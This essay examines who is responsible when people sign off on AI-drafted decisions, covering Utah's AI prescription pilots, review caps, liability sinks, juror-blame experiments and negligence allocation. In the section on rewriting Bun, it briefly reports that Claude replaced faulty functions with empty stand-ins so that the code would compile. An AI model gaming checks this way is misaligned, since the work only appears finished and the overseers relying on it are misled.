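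The case for caps rests mostly on this sort of arithmetic. Xu's study and the mammography experiments tested how people use the evidence in front of them, not how the share of errors they catch changes with the length of the queue. More time may do little for an approver who already believes the draft. A cap can also harm claimants without an income, who wait longer if the agency doesn't hire more staff. A cap on the number of files treats a ten-page record like a 600-page one, which gives staff a reason to avoid long records. It would be better to cap the total checking time that a day's files require.

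Utah may write something like a cap into law. On 24 November 2026 the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a draft law on AI in medicine for the legislature's 2027 session. According to Nonalgorithmic, a "meaningful review" under the draft requires a licensed provider to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it, with authority to change or reject it. A review does not count if the clinician is too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to judge each output properly, or if the output goes ahead unless the clinician stops it.

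That last rule concerns control. A decision should wait until the approver acts, so that her silence does no harm beyond the delay. If it goes out by default, she can end up approving it because she was tired or absent.

The approver also needs to be able to send a file back without it counting against her. If her manager counts only finished files, every return makes her look slow, as Debby Day's corrections at Cigna seem to have done. The simplest remedy is to count a returned file as finished. The file and her reason for returning it should then go to someone who can obtain the missing evidence. If the file goes back into the same tool, she may get the same draft with different wording, and if it goes to another approver, the employer may keep trying approvers until one signs.

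Approvers who can return files without penalty may be tempted to send back difficult ones that they could have decided themselves. A manager can review a few returns each month to see whether the reasons were good. Some unnecessary returns are worth accepting, because an approver who is afraid to return a file doesn't have much control over it.

The Utah draft would also forbid hospitals from making the use of an AI tool a condition of employment. Kiener's argument about volunteering depends on the approver being free to decline, and an approver is freer to decline if she can do the case without the tool and keep her job.

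### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is testing a way to phase out physician approval. In October 2026 it allowed the company Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions with an AI system that chooses from a short list of topical treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

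The physician's review means something different at each stage. For patient 60, it means she judged the prescription suitable for him before he received it. She can stop a mistake, and she can answer for the decision if she saw the information the AI used.

For patient 300, she promises only to look at the prescription soon and correct it if it is wrong. He may already have used the cream, so she can shorten the effects of a mistake but can't prevent it. A mistake with an acne cream may mean a few days of sore skin, but the same arrangement would be reckless for a drug that can cause serious harm in one dose.

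By patient 900, probably no physician will look at the prescription at all. The weekly sample supports a promise that the process makes mistakes rarely enough. If this patient asks why he received a particular cream, the physician who checks the sample cannot say that she chose or approved it, so the company has to answer him. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company is "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service, and it is not allowed to exclude its legal liability for physical harm in its terms of use.

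Utah's draft law reflects these differences. Under it, checking a sample or checking after the output has reached the patient does not count as meaningful review. By that standard, meaningful review in the acne pilot ends with the 100th patient. The draft would still permit such systems, but only under a special agreement with the state like the one Nolla has.

A staged scheme also provides evidence about the tool before the state relies on it, though 100 patients don't provide much. If the physician finds no mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be about 3%, and after 500 it could be about 0.6%. A dangerous mistake that occurs once in 1,000 prescriptions has only a 10% chance of appearing in the first 100 and a 39% chance in the first 500. These figures assume that she recognises every mistake, and the evidence from other doctors gives little reason to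 expect that.

An organisation that copies the scheme should therefore make each step depend on the errors found as well as the number of cases. It should also return to full approval when the vendor changes the model, because the earlier results came from a different system.

Utah's older pilot has moved more slowly than its plan might suggest. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs, and physicians were to review the output for the first 250 patients, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). In April, the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the pilot. In November, a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request (Tanner, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, 2026).

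### Explaining the work on video

An employer can also require the signer to explain the work. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying this for its 2027 meeting. Its program committee said AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission must therefore come with a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may use AI, but they may submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and carry their names.

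The video mainly tests whether a person can answer for the proof she submits. Someone who knows she will have to explain a proof has a reason to learn it before submitting it, so the rule may also improve her knowledge. The video doesn't show that the proof is correct, since people can explain a mistaken argument clearly and sincerely.

There is no evidence yet that the rule works. It has not kept the number of submissions down. The public list showed 1,665 in November 2026, about twice as many as at earlier meetings. If each video lasts ten minutes, watching them all once would take 277 hours. An author could also read out a script that an AI wrote. Faking a five-minute conversation would be much harder, because the author would have to answer questions.

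The equivalent for an approver is to state the reason for each decision in her own words and name the evidence that persuaded her. At two minutes a file, the examiner with 13 files would spend 26 minutes a day on this. The statements would soon turn into stock phrases if nobody read them, so a supervisor should ask follow-up questions about a few. If the supervisor asked what reason the worker gave for missing three shifts, a referee would go to the transcript to answer.

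### A million lines of code

Sometimes there is too much work for any person to read, and the signer can only vouch for the process. Jarred Sumner faced this in May 2026 when he used AI to rewrite Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he moved 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with up to 64 copies of the AI model Claude working at once. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, so he had an interest in the result.

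The finished change added 1,009,272 lines. To read them all in eleven days, Sumner would have had to read more than one line a second without sleeping. At 400 lines an hour, which would be fairly quick for careful work, reading them would take about 2,500 hours, or 315 eight-hour days, not counting the time to compare them with the old code. Sumner read a good deal of the new code beside the old, but reading every line was never the safeguard.

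Most of Sumner's confidence came from Bun's existing tests, which run the program and check that it does what it should, whichever language it is written in. On one operating system they made 1,386,826 checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code only when every test passed on all six platforms, after confirming that the tests were actually running. Before that, at least two further copies of Claude had reviewed each change. They saw the change without the reasoning behind it and were told to assume it was wrong.

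He also watched for faults in the process. When he asked for code that would compile, Claude began replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins. He rewrote the instructions instead of repairing the functions by hand, and the problem stopped within hours.

The tests missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the rewrite and broke afterwards, all since fixed. In one, the AI had left in the code a temporary value that a comment described as a stand-in. This cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, too few for some real projects. A person who read that line might well have questioned it. Nineteen regressions is few for a million lines, but the list includes only the faults that somebody noticed.

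Sumner can honestly promise that the new program passes the old one's tests and that he supervised how it was made, but not that every line is right. He meets the knowledge and control conditions for the promise he can make because he chose the tool, wrote its instructions, saw its failures and could stop it.

Few offices could promise even as much as he did. Bun had a working original and a huge collection of tests that people had written before the AI started. Its users would complain when something broke, and merging the code did not yet release it as a finished version. A benefits agency has no list of the correct results for next month's appeals. It can test a tool on closed cases, but a worker who wrongly loses her appeal may never find out that the tool left out her explanation, in which case she can't report the fault.

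### An owner instead of an approver

An organisation could stop asking people to approve individual cases and name an owner of the system instead. The owner would decide where the system may operate, monitor its errors and withdraw it if necessary. Two proposals in American medicine would give this role a legal form.

Under Utah's draft law, if a system acts before a clinician's review, whoever controls it would count as a health care provider, and patients could sue them for malpractice. That includes the developer and anyone else who can configure or disable the system. A model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group, would go further. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), the bill would license companies to treat patients through AI without a human supervising each case. Idaho and Iowa considered earlier versions but did not pass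 them. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a draft for state legislators, would create the same kind of provider.

The case for naming an owner instead of an approver is strong when approvers don't improve accuracy, or when they spoil more correct results than they fix wrong ones. An owner can do more about the system's faults than an approver working through a queue. The developer can no longer count on a reviewer to catch the remaining mistakes, and the organisation can no longer use the approver as a scapegoat. In Europe, people would also regain legal protections that apply to automated decisions but can be lost when a human reviews them.

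Doctors disagree about how much of their work could be done this way. The Utah Academy of Family Physicians had "significant concerns" about the Doctronic pilot and thinks human involvement is still necessary (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). Lance Downing, a physician at Stanford, did not see the pilot as a major concern.

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, argued in a letter to the Utah office that renewing a prescription often takes individual judgement. The patient's condition may have changed, a blood test may be overdue or a new drug may interact with the old one. This is a good argument for keeping a doctor only if she talks to the patient or reads the patient's record, since a doctor who just clicks through a list of renewals won't know that a blood test is overdue either.

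A more serious objection is that an owner can't explain an individual decision to the person it affected. She can explain how the system works and how often it fails, but the worker who lost her benefits wants to know why the agency ignored what she said about the phone number. To answer her, someone would have to read the transcript and reconsider the appeal. Offering this review only on request isn't enough, because few people may appeal, as Cigna's estimate suggests. A person should therefore decide each refusal before it takes effect, as California requires for medical treatment, while the system approves straightforward claims by itself.

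The owner may also have no more real power than the approver did. Dennis Thompson's warning about leaders who "take responsibility" as a ritual applies to a manager who signs an annual statement about a tool she can't switch off. An owner does not yet control the system if she can't supply the details that Utah's draft would require a hospital to put in writing: which version of each tool it runs, which patients the tool covers, who may act on its output, and who learns of its failures.

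She also needs evidence that the system is good enough. The American Medical Association thinks that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence, as Bruce reported in *AMA* (2026). The Cicero bill is weak on this point because a company would automatically receive a provisional licence, based on its own sworn statement, if the state did not decide on its application within 90 days.

Removing individual approval therefore makes sense where the organisation has found by measurement that its approvers don't improve the results, and where people notice mistakes quickly and can undo them. Decisions about acne creams may turn out to meet those conditions, but refusals of asylum do not, because an official may never hear what happened to the person she sent back.

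## Dividing blame after a wrong approval

Even a well-designed approval process will let some wrong decisions through, and somebody then has to work out who was at fault and who should pay. The approver's name is on the decision, but other people may have had a much better chance of preventing the error.

### Crumple zones and liability sinks

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, a person with limited control over it can end up absorbing the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. The term *moral crumple zone* comes from the front of a car, which car makers design to crumple in a crash so that the metal absorbs the force instead of the driver.

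One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But managers had ignored repeated problems with the filters that set off the accident, and the designers had left out the gauge. Two weeks after the accident, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed it mainly on human error. A person who makes a serious mistake, as the operators did, can still be in a crumple zone if she takes far more than her share of the blame.

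Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses. Its screen indicated that it had not delivered a dose, so technicians gave another. Newspapers blamed the computer. The story came out nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians had no way to know that anything was wrong, apart from patients' complaints of pain. An approver who signs a draft with a hidden omission may know just as little, but her signature gives people someone to blame before anyone has examined the software.

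Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, describe a legal counterpart in England. A *liability sink* is a person who had little influence over how an AI reached its recommendation but absorbs legal liability for it, as a heat sink absorbs heat from a machine.

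Injured patients have practical reasons to blame the doctor rather than the developer. To win a product liability claim against the developer, a patient must identify and prove a defect, which requires expensive experts, and English law may not count software as a product if it comes without hardware. Showing that a doctor was careless takes less evidence. If the court finds her at fault, her employer is *vicariously liable*, meaning that it must pay for her negligence, so the patient also gets a defendant with money. The doctor can ask the developer to contribute, but she would have the same trouble proving the defect, and the developer may have excluded such claims in its contract.

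Approvers who deserve the blame may also say that they are in a crumple zone. The lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn* could have exposed the invented cases with a spot check, so the judge who disciplined them did not put them in one. To show that a particular approver is in a crumple zone, one would need evidence that

- she could not realistically have caught the error, for example because most competent colleagues sign the same file when they get the same records and the same amount of time;
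- somebody else could have prevented it more easily, such as a manager who saw the error reports;
- she took most of the blame anyway, for example because her employer retrained or disciplined her and left the tool unchanged.

People can often recognise a liability sink before anything goes wrong. An approver is probably in one if her job description makes her responsible for every error, the vendor's contract excludes the vendor's liability and her timetable leaves no room for checks. *Humans Outside the Loop* lists contractual limits among the things that separate companies that create AI products from the harm they cause.

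### How responsible approvers feel

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched videos of ten flights that ran into trouble, such as bad weather. For each flight, they saw six actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI left all six selectable or greyed out all but four, two or one as unsafe. The drone crashed on the last flight whatever people chose, and they then rated how responsible they felt on a seven-point scale.

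People left with one action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, but they did not hold the developer more responsible. The other three groups did not differ significantly, so two actions were enough to restore the feeling of responsibility. People with one action also made the best decisions, because the AI never greyed out the correct action. Those with two did no better than those with six.

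The group with one option was most like an approver, who can usually only sign or refuse. They could also reject the action, but did so in only 22 of 700 decisions, probably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone. Similarly, the nurses who refused to sign the newborn's discharge could not change the result by doing so.

Feeling responsible does not prove that a person is responsible. Nobody could have prevented the last crash, yet people with six options felt more responsible afterwards than people with one. (Some may have been thinking of crashes they had caused earlier.) People can also feel too little responsibility. Jeffrey Stephan may have felt nothing about any one of his affidavits, but he was still to blame for swearing to them.

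An employer could exploit the finding by adding a token choice. Suppose a benefits tool offers the referee two versions of a denial that differ only in wording. She would probably feel more responsible for the result and accept blame more readily, but she would be no more likely to notice that the tool had left out the worker's explanation. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices.

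Clinicians who sign AI-drafted notes seem well aware that they are taking responsibility for the AI's errors. Atiku and Olakotan (2026), in *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, analysed 484 comments from 120 Reddit threads. "As soon as you hit sign, that hallucination becomes your responsibility," one person wrote. Another complained that employers discourage proofreading by rewarding productivity above everything else. A third described a note that listed a woman's own bone or joint problem but also her husband's internal bleeding, and said that "it all sounded reasonable". Someone else admitted to leaving most of the AI's assessments and treatment plans unchanged. Atiku and Olakotan conclude that the signature is a "legal shock absorber" for the institution.

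One psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* likewise said that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault. These comments reflect what some clinicians believe, and a court might disagree. But the belief itself can do harm, because a doctor who finds an AI error in a note she has signed may keep quiet if she thinks reporting it means admitting fault.

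### How other people assign blame

In June 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues published an experiment in *NEJM AI* on how jurors might judge radiologists. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the design. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two patients suing a radiologist, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed chest abnormality. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but the researchers varied whether there was an AI, whether it had found the problem and whether participants learned its error rate.

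In the brain-bleed case, 56% sided with the patient when there was no AI, 50% when the AI also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI found it. In the other case, which 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) describes as lung cancer, 79% sided with the patient when the AI found the problem, and about 65% did when the AI missed it or there was no AI. An AI that made the same mistake therefore gave the radiologist no significant protection. The AI's miss helped the radiologist more when participants also learned how often its all-clears were wrong, and only 34% then sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case.

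It is reasonable to blame a radiologist more if she dismissed a warning, but a juror sees only the warning that turned out to be right. If an AI flags 100 scans and only five have a bleed, a good radiologist must dismiss 95 flags, yet people will judge her by the one she wrongly dismisses. The follow-up study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, suggests that she can protect herself by reading the scan before she sees the AI's result.

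People also judge doctors more kindly when the AI agrees with them. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, analysed judgements by 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. Each read about a cancer patient who came to harm after a doctor gave either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one, with or against an AI's advice. They rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a seven-point scale. These are the Americans' average ratings:

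| Dose the doctor gave | AI had advised it | AI had advised the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's agreement raised the rating by 0.42 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. This effect was modest, but larger than the 0.29-point increase from giving the standard dose. The American results matched those of a 2020 experiment by Kevin Tobia and colleagues, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* Among the German physicians, whose profession supplies the experts that German courts rely on, the AI's agreement had the largest effect when the doctor gave the unusual dose.

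Together these experiments suggest that an approver who doubts a recommendation often risks less blame by signing it. If she overrules the AI and turns out to be wrong, people will probably judge her more harshly than if she had made the same mistake with its support. An employer who wants her to catch errors has to offset this, for instance by promising to defend her when she overrules the AI and records a good reason.

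Observers do make some allowance for an approver with little control. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, Liu and Li (2026) gave 300 adults aged 18 to 35 one of three accounts of a legal decision that had given too little weight to mitigating facts. Participants rated the human reviewer's responsibility at 5.56 out of 7 when the AI had only searched for and organised documents, 4.44 when it had drafted a recommendation that the reviewer could inspect and reject, and 3.87 when the reviewer had mainly looked for obvious procedural errors. The AI's rating rose from 1.99 in the first account to 4.76 in the third. The accounts differed in several ways at once, so we can't tell which difference affected the ratings. Participants rated only the reviewer and the AI, although the people who built the tool or set up the review might have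 deserved more blame than either.

A jury has divided fault between a driver overseeing a machine and the machine's maker. In 2019 George McGee drove a Tesla with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, through a Florida intersection at about 62 miles an hour, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla must pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. A judge upheld the verdict in February (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026), and Tesla's appeal was pending in July (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026). Because a driver can look at the road, the split is a poor guide for approvers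 who have only a case file.

### Negligence when checking is impracticable

Negligence law makes people pay for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. Selbst (2020) points out in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that no theory of negligence assigns liability to someone who could not have prevented the harm by taking greater care. An approver who had no practical way to check the AI's work therefore has a good defence, but the injured person may get nothing, which would be a legal version of the culpability gap. Selbst expects this to happen regularly with AI that advises people, because its errors will stop being the operator's fault and become "statistical certainties" built into the technology.

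Most checks are expensive rather than impossible, and courts often weigh the expense with a formula named after the American judge Learned Hand. A person is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose an AI summary leaves out a dangerous fact in one file in 1,000, and each such omission causes $200,000 of harm. The expected loss is $200 a file. If a doctor could find the fact only by reading the whole record for ten hours, at $60 an hour, the check would cost $600, so she is not negligent if she skips it. If links to the record let her find it in ten minutes, the check costs $10, so she is.

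The developer may be able to prevent the harm even more cheaply. A $500,000 fix to a tool that hospitals use on 100,000 files would cost $5 a file. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin applies Guido Calabresi's principle that whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost should be liable, and argues that this is often the developer. Htin also notes that the doctor's burden approaches infinity if a hospital buys a tool to detect patterns that no person can see.

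The employer largely determines how much a check costs the approver. If a hospital leaves out the links, a $10 check becomes a $600 one. That gives its doctor a defence and makes it harder for the patient to recover anything through her. A court can prevent this only if it also asks what precautions the hospital should have taken.

Under *strict liability*, the developer or the organisation using the tool would compensate the patient without anyone having to prove carelessness. The company best able to fix the tool would then have a reason to do so. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that developers who can't be held liable have no incentive to improve their systems beyond what is profitable. The EU's new product liability rules go part of the way towards strict liability. Htin explains that if an AI system is so complex that a victim would find it excessively difficult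 to show how it caused the harm, the court must presume that it did unless the developer rebuts the presumption.

Htin would still keep negligence as the main test, because strict liability might discourage innovation and make open-source developers liable for other people's misuse of their work. Insurance is another option. Lawton and colleagues discuss a proposal by Helen Smith and Kit Fotheringham for clinicians and developers to share the risk through a joint scheme that would compensate patients. An insurer could charge more for tools with bad records, but it would need data on the tools' errors, which few hospitals collect.

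Selbst objects that if liability moved to the manufacturer, professionals could "disclaim their duties of care by buying a fancier computer". A doctor who knows the manufacturer will pay may stop opening the patient's record.

But employed doctors seldom pay for their mistakes now, because their employers do. Doctors would still have other reasons to be careful, such as concern for their patients, their reputations and their licences. The law could also let whoever compensates the patient recover part of the money from an approver who skipped a check she had time for. Selbst's objection is more worrying when applied to employers. A hospital that never paid for AI errors could halve its doctors' checking time at no cost to itself, so it should keep paying for harm that its own staffing or set-up made more likely.

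### One wrong approval, four allocations

Suppose a man with an irregular heartbeat took a blood thinner until it made his stomach bleed, and a specialist stopped the drug. The specialist's letter is in his record as a scanned image, but his medicine list still includes the drug. He later spends a week in hospital with pneumonia. An AI tool that can't read scanned letters drafts his discharge summary, with an instruction for his family doctor to continue the blood thinner. A hospital doctor who never met him signs the summary after the patient has gone home. His family doctor prescribes the drug, and he bleeds again and needs surgery.

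Suppose first that the hospital doctor could not open scanned letters and nothing else she saw mentioned the bleed. She had ten minutes for the summary and used them well. The hospital had tested the tool for invented facts but not for omissions. The developer had never tested it on scanned letters, although hospital records contain many of them. The table shows a reasonable division of the cost in this case, and then as three changes are added one at a time. The percentages are rough judgements, and a jury could reasonably choose others.

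| Facts | Approver | Hospital | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| She could not open the letter | 0% | 70% | 30% |
| She could open it and had time to read it | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| She could open it but had two minutes for each summary | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| The developer also knew that the tool skipped scanned letters | 5% | 35% | 60% |

In the original case the doctor is not to blame, because she had no reason to suspect the omission and no way to find it. The hospital pays most because it made her sign without the source record and had not looked for omissions. But under English law, the patient can't rely on vicarious liability if the doctor was not negligent. He would have to sue the hospital for the way it organised the work, which is harder to prove, so his lawyer has a reason to argue that the doctor was careless.

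If the letter was in a list beside the draft and she had time to read it, she is to blame in the ordinary way, because a careful doctor checks that a patient should still be taking a drug this dangerous before telling someone to continue it. The hospital and the developer are still partly to blame, because her carelessness does not excuse theirs.

If the hospital then gives her 60 summaries to sign in two hours, most of the blame moves back to the hospital. She keeps a small share because she signed without saying she had not read the letters. If she warned her manager in writing that she couldn't read them, and he told her to carry on, her share should be close to zero.

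Finally, suppose another hospital had reported the fault six months earlier, and the developer had neither fixed it nor told its other customers. Htin argues that failing to repair a known fault should count as negligence, especially since a developer can often send out a software update cheaply. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that courts should not excuse developers just because the exact path to the harm was novel or obscure. By that argument, the developer has no excuse even if nobody could have predicted this particular bleed, because it knew that the tool ignored letters from specialists. The hospital's share of the blame falls because it might have withdrawn the tool if it had known about the fault.

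These percentages divide only the cost. Each party still owes the patient an explanation of its part, whatever its share. The doctor can tell him what she looked at before she signed, the hospital can explain why she had two minutes, and the developer can explain why it did not disclose the fault. If the developer had warned the hospital, and the hospital had kept using the tool without telling its doctors, most of the developer's 60% would move to the hospital.
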